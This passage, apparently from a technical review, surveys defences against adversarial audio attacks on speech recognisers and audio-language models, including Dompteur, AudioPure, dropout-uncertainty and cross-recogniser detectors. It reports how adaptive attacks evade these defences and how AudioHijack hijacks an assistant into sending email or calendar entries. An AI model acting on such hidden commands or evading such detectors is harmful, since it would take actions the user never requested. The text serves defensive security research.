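The simple distortions failed against quiet perturbations. An AUC of 0.11 means the attacks' transcripts were usually more stable than those of harmless speech. Mel inversion failed only when the perturbation was about 30 times as large as that needed to fool an undefended recogniser. The researchers put the background noise of a quiet room at about 31 dB below a person talking, so people would hear a perturbation at −15 dB.

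Mel inversion is also fairly fast. It took 0.6 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech, and the two transcriptions can run in parallel. But the result depends on how good the attack used in the test was. Attacks on rounding and filtering needed only a crude estimate of the gradient, while attacks on mel inversion and LPC needed a more accurate one. A future attacker may find a quieter perturbation.

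### Removing inaudible sound

Attackers often hide perturbations below the masking thresholds that louder sounds create. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) added a filter to a hybrid recogniser built with Kaldi to remove such perturbations. The filter deletes sounds below the threshold of hearing and all sounds outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. The setting Φ raises the threshold by a chosen number of decibels, so that the filter also deletes some faint audible sounds.

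Removing the inaudible parts of speech raised an ordinary Kaldi recogniser's word error rate from 5.9% to 8.7%, so it had been relying partly on sound that people cannot hear. A recogniser trained on filtered speech had an error rate of 6.1%.

For the adaptive attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues calculated gradients through both filters and set no limit on loudness. They tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings of speech as "send secret financial report". The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over short segments of the successful attacks.

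| Filter | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

At Φ = 0 dB, which removes only inaudible sound, the attack always worked and needed just 2.4 dB more noise. The strictest filter stopped all 50 attempts, though this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. It also raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 7.8%.

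The study's headline result is that attackers had to add 24 dB more noise on average than in a well-hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi. That average covers only the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12 dB. The general trend towards noisier attacks is better supported. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily distinguish the attacks on the filtered recogniser from untouched recordings.

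Dompteur makes perturbations audible, which helps only if somebody notices them and finds them suspicious. At Φ = 6 dB, 45 of 50 attacks hidden in music still worked. AudioHijack's artificial echo may be harder to defend against in this way, because it is meant to sound natural rather than to be inaudible. Eisenhofer and colleagues say Dompteur suits any recogniser, but they tested it only on Kaldi.

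### Purification and adversarial training

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data step by step. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) presents AudioPure, which uses such a model to clean a recording before a classifier receives it. AudioPure first adds a little random noise to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. Training requires no examples of attacks, so the defence should not be limited to known ones. Too little added noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much damages the speech.

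AudioPure handles single-word commands, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), so it is closer to a defence for keyword spotters than for recognisers of free speech. Restoring one word from a short list is easier than restoring a sentence, so success with single words would not show that AudioPure would also work on sentences. A later method, WavePurifier, extends purification to longer recordings.

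Adversarial training instead changes the recogniser, by adding perturbed recordings with correct transcripts to its training data. Kürzinger and colleagues tested this on their recogniser, which combines a CTC output and an attention decoder. With both parts and a language model in use, the word error rate under attack was 92% for the ordinary recogniser and 58% to 60% for the adversarially trained versions. Errors on ordinary speech also fell slightly, from 18.3% to about 17%.

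Even after adversarial training, the recogniser still got more than half of the words wrong under attack. The ordinary recogniser had about four times as many parameters, so the training may not account for the whole difference between them. The researchers tested with the same kind of single-step attack that they had used in training, and it only had to cause errors, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial training would stop an attacker from inserting a chosen command.

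### The same defences on two end-to-end recognisers

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested whether defences carry over from one architecture to another. They trained DeepSpeech 2, a CTC network, and Espresso, an encoder-decoder, on the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

One defence was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the recording to try to mask the perturbation. The other was a vocoder, a generative network that rebuilds the waveform from its mel spectrogram. This resembles WaveGuard's mel inversion, but the recogniser transcribes the rebuilt sound with no comparison of two transcripts.

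The table shows the results of a targeted attack, hidden by auditory masking, on 100 recordings. In the last column, a low error rate means that the recogniser transcribed the sentence the attacker wanted.

| Recogniser | Defence | WER, no attack | WER against the spoken words | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | None | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| | Random noise, in training and use | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
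| | Vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| | Vocoder, random noise in training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| | The same, attacker includes the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso | None | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| | Random noise, in training and use | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
| | Vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| | Vocoder, random noise in training | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

Random noise spoiled most of the attacker's sentence on DeepSpeech 2 but only about a quarter of it on Espresso. This difference may have more to do with the strength of the perturbations than with architecture, because the same random noise masks a loud perturbation less well. To make the attack work on Espresso, Żelasko and colleagues set the initial limit on the perturbation's loudest sample 75 times as high as for DeepSpeech 2. They use the strength of the Espresso perturbations to explain another of their results.

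The vocoder transferred better between recognisers. It blocked the attacker's sentence on both, and with Espresso it also recovered most of the owner's words when the training had included random noise. When the attacker calculated gradients through the vocoder, DeepSpeech 2 still did not transcribe her sentence, but it lost nearly everything the owner said. The researchers did not repeat this adaptive attack on Espresso because of the computing time. WaveGuard's mel inversion failed once the attacker could make the perturbation louder, and the vocoder might fail in the same way.

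Another of their experiments shows that a training technique can help against one attack and hurt against another. Espresso's standard training already included label smoothing, which discourages a network from being overconfident. At the same noise limit, Espresso's error rate under a seven-step attack was 23% with label smoothing and 59% without it. Under a single-step attack, it was 65% with label smoothing and 22% without. Label smoothing made almost no difference against the targeted attack.

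### Measuring uncertainty

Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, made small random changes to the recogniser rather than the sound. They used dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units and is normally used only in training. They ran each recording through DeepSpeech 50 times with dropout on and counted how many letters differed between the transcripts. The transcripts of perturbed recordings varied more than those of untouched ones.

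The detector was 96.5% accurate against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but 88.5% accurate when the attacker computed the perturbation with dropout switched on. At the lower accuracy, it would reject about one ordinary command in nine if its error rate were the same for ordinary and adversarial recordings.

The detector switched off 10% of the units, whereas the adaptive attacker trained with 5%. At 10%, Jayashankar and colleagues found it nearly impossible to compute a working perturbation. They also failed to find one in a reasonable time that survived both dropout and noise reduction. These results are encouraging, but an attacker with more time or a better method might succeed. The defence compares finished transcripts, so it could work with other architectures, though they tested it only on DeepSpeech. Running a large model 50 times per command would also take a lot of computation.

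### Agreement between recognisers

Perturbations fitted closely to one recogniser rarely work on another, so a second recogniser can act as a check. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the transcripts from an old version of DeepSpeech with those from a newer version, Google's speech service and Amazon's. They first converted the words to phonetic codes so that different spellings of the same sound would not count as disagreement.

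With all three checks, the detector was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 perturbed recordings and 2,400 ordinary ones. It raised a false alarm on about one ordinary recording in 2,400. With only the newer DeepSpeech as a check, accuracy was still 99.56%, despite the nearly identical architecture. With only Kaldi, it fell below 80%, because Kaldi transcribed ordinary speech poorly. The ordinary recordings were audiobooks, and commands from a noisy kitchen would probably cause more disagreement between the recognisers, and so more false alarms.

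An adaptive attacker has to fool all the recognisers at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this by computing a perturbation for Kaldi and then altering the result to fool DeepSpeech, but the final sound fooled only DeepSpeech, evidently because the second step undid the first. They did not try minimising the losses for both recognisers together, as the adaptive attack on WaveGuard did for two versions of one recording. They simulated successful attacks on several recognisers by making up similarity scores, not by producing sounds.

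Later evidence on how attacks transfer between recognisers suggests that some pairs are unsafe. In some tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, DeepSpeech and Microsoft's services would have agreed on the attacker's words. Two recognisers built on the same public encoder would also be a poor choice, but Whisper and wav2vec look like a better pair.

### Trials on audio-language models

An audio-language model can answer the same request in many ways, so comparing its answers letter by letter doesn't work. When Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to detect AudioHijack, they instead compared the model's output probabilities before and after distorting the audio. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four distortions they tried, barely better than guessing. They suggest that the distortions did not remove the artificial echo and that the probabilities were too unstable to compare.

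The four distortions tested (rounding, resampling, filtering and LPC) clearly failed to carry over, but mel inversion, WaveGuard's best defence, remains untested there. A related detector hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much the probabilities changed. It did better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. With the threshold set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both would be 21% to 36%.

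Chen and colleagues also prompted the model to check whether its own answer fitted the user's request. This self-reflection caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. It missed almost every attack that made the model refuse to help or report that it could not hear the audio, because such answers look like ordinary failures.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 carries an attack. With a 4% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 400 false alarms for each attack. It would catch only 28% of attacks, so it would raise more than 1,400 false alarms for each one caught. A user who makes ten requests a day would get a false alarm every two or three days.

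The most successful detector examined the model's attention. AudioHijack pulls attention towards the recording, which leaves a pattern that a simple classifier can learn. The detector's precision was 0.98 and its recall 0.93. When the attacker reduced this pull, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

If half of the test recordings were attacks, these figures imply that the detector rejected 2% of harmless recordings before the attacker adapted and nearly 8% afterwards. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 190 false alarms per attack at the first rate and 770 at the second. The detector also needs access to the model's attention weights, so a company that rents its model from a provider may be unable to use the detector.

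### Inaudible commands and fragile perturbations

A detector that looks for fragile perturbations may let an ultrasonic or laser command through, because the microphone has recorded real speech. If the recording contains a clear "open the door", the transcript should stay the same after mel inversion or with some of the network's units switched off, and several good recognisers would agree on it. Purification might help the attacker by removing some of the noise added by her equipment. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker can always replace a recording with the spoken command, and that no recogniser can block this without also blocking legitimate commands.

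A weak or badly distorted ultrasonic command might be unstable enough to raise an alarm, but so might a mumbled command from the owner.

VRIFLE sends a computed perturbation by ultrasound. The perturbation may well be fragile, so WaveGuard might catch the original version of the attack. But mel inversion and Dompteur protect people mainly by forcing the attacker to add more noise, which people nearby would hear. They can't hear VRIFLE's ultrasound, so an adaptive version could use a stronger perturbation without being noticed.

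The next table compares the defences by architecture and attack type. The architecture columns cover computed perturbations, and the last column covers spoken commands sent by ultrasound or light. "Untested" means the combination was not tested in any of these studies. None of the studies covered classical recognisers or transducers.

| Defence | Hybrid | CTC | Encoder-decoder | Audio-language model | Inaudible spoken command |
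|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distort and compare transcripts | Untested | Mel inversion and LPC resisted quiet adaptive attacks | Worked, no adaptive attack | Failed, mel inversion untested | Untested |
| Remove inaudible sound | Strict filter resisted adaptive attacks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Vocoder | Untested | Adaptive attack caused errors but did not force the sentence | Worked, no adaptive attack | Untested | Untested |
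| Randomised smoothing | Untested | Spoiled most of the forced sentence | Spoiled about a quarter | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Untested | Reduced errors in a combined CTC and attention model | Same combined model | Untested | Untested |
| Dropout uncertainty | Untested | 88.5% accurate under adaptive attack | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Agreement between recognisers | Untested | Worked, joint attack only simulated | Untested | Untested | Untested |
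| Attention detector | Untested | Untested | Untested | Recall fell to 0.69 under adaptive attack | Untested |

### Voice matching, confirmation and limits on actions

Voice matching checks who is speaking, so a device maker can keep it when the recogniser changes. The phones tested in 2017 and 2019 applied it only to the wake word. If they applied it to the whole command, a command hidden in a song would have to fool the voice check as well as the recogniser.

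Voice checks may be vulnerable too, because they also rely on neural networks that perturbations can mislead, so they need their own defence. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes several ways to clean recordings before the check. One earlier method produces better sound than AudioPure's approach, but it takes longer and must be trained on many perturbed recordings.

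It also gives little protection when the owner unknowingly takes part in the attack. With AudioHijack she makes the request herself, and with VRIFLE the recording contains her own voice along with the perturbation.

A confirmation step comes later, just before the action. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation stalled many of AudioHijack's attempts to send email, but nobody had designed them as a security measure. If the requests depend on the model's output, a perturbation that controls that output may suppress them, so the software that carries out the tool call should require the confirmation.

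An attacker who can send "open the garage door" by ultrasound can also confirm the command by sending "yes". A button on the owner's phone would be harder to trigger by sound. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and content taken directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely.

A spoken PIN is another form of confirmation, and its strength depends on how many guesses the system allows. With three attempts, an attacker has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

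Makers can also restrict what a voice command may do. If a device never unlocks doors by voice, an attacker cannot open one with a hidden command. Narrower rules would inconvenience the owner less. An assistant might send email only to people in her contacts, or require confirmation on screen before sending calendar entries to a new address. Such a rule should have stopped AudioHijack's calendar attack if the attacker's address was not among the contacts, though Chen and colleagues did not test one. It would not stop an attack that makes the assistant give false information or refuse to help, because neither requires a tool.
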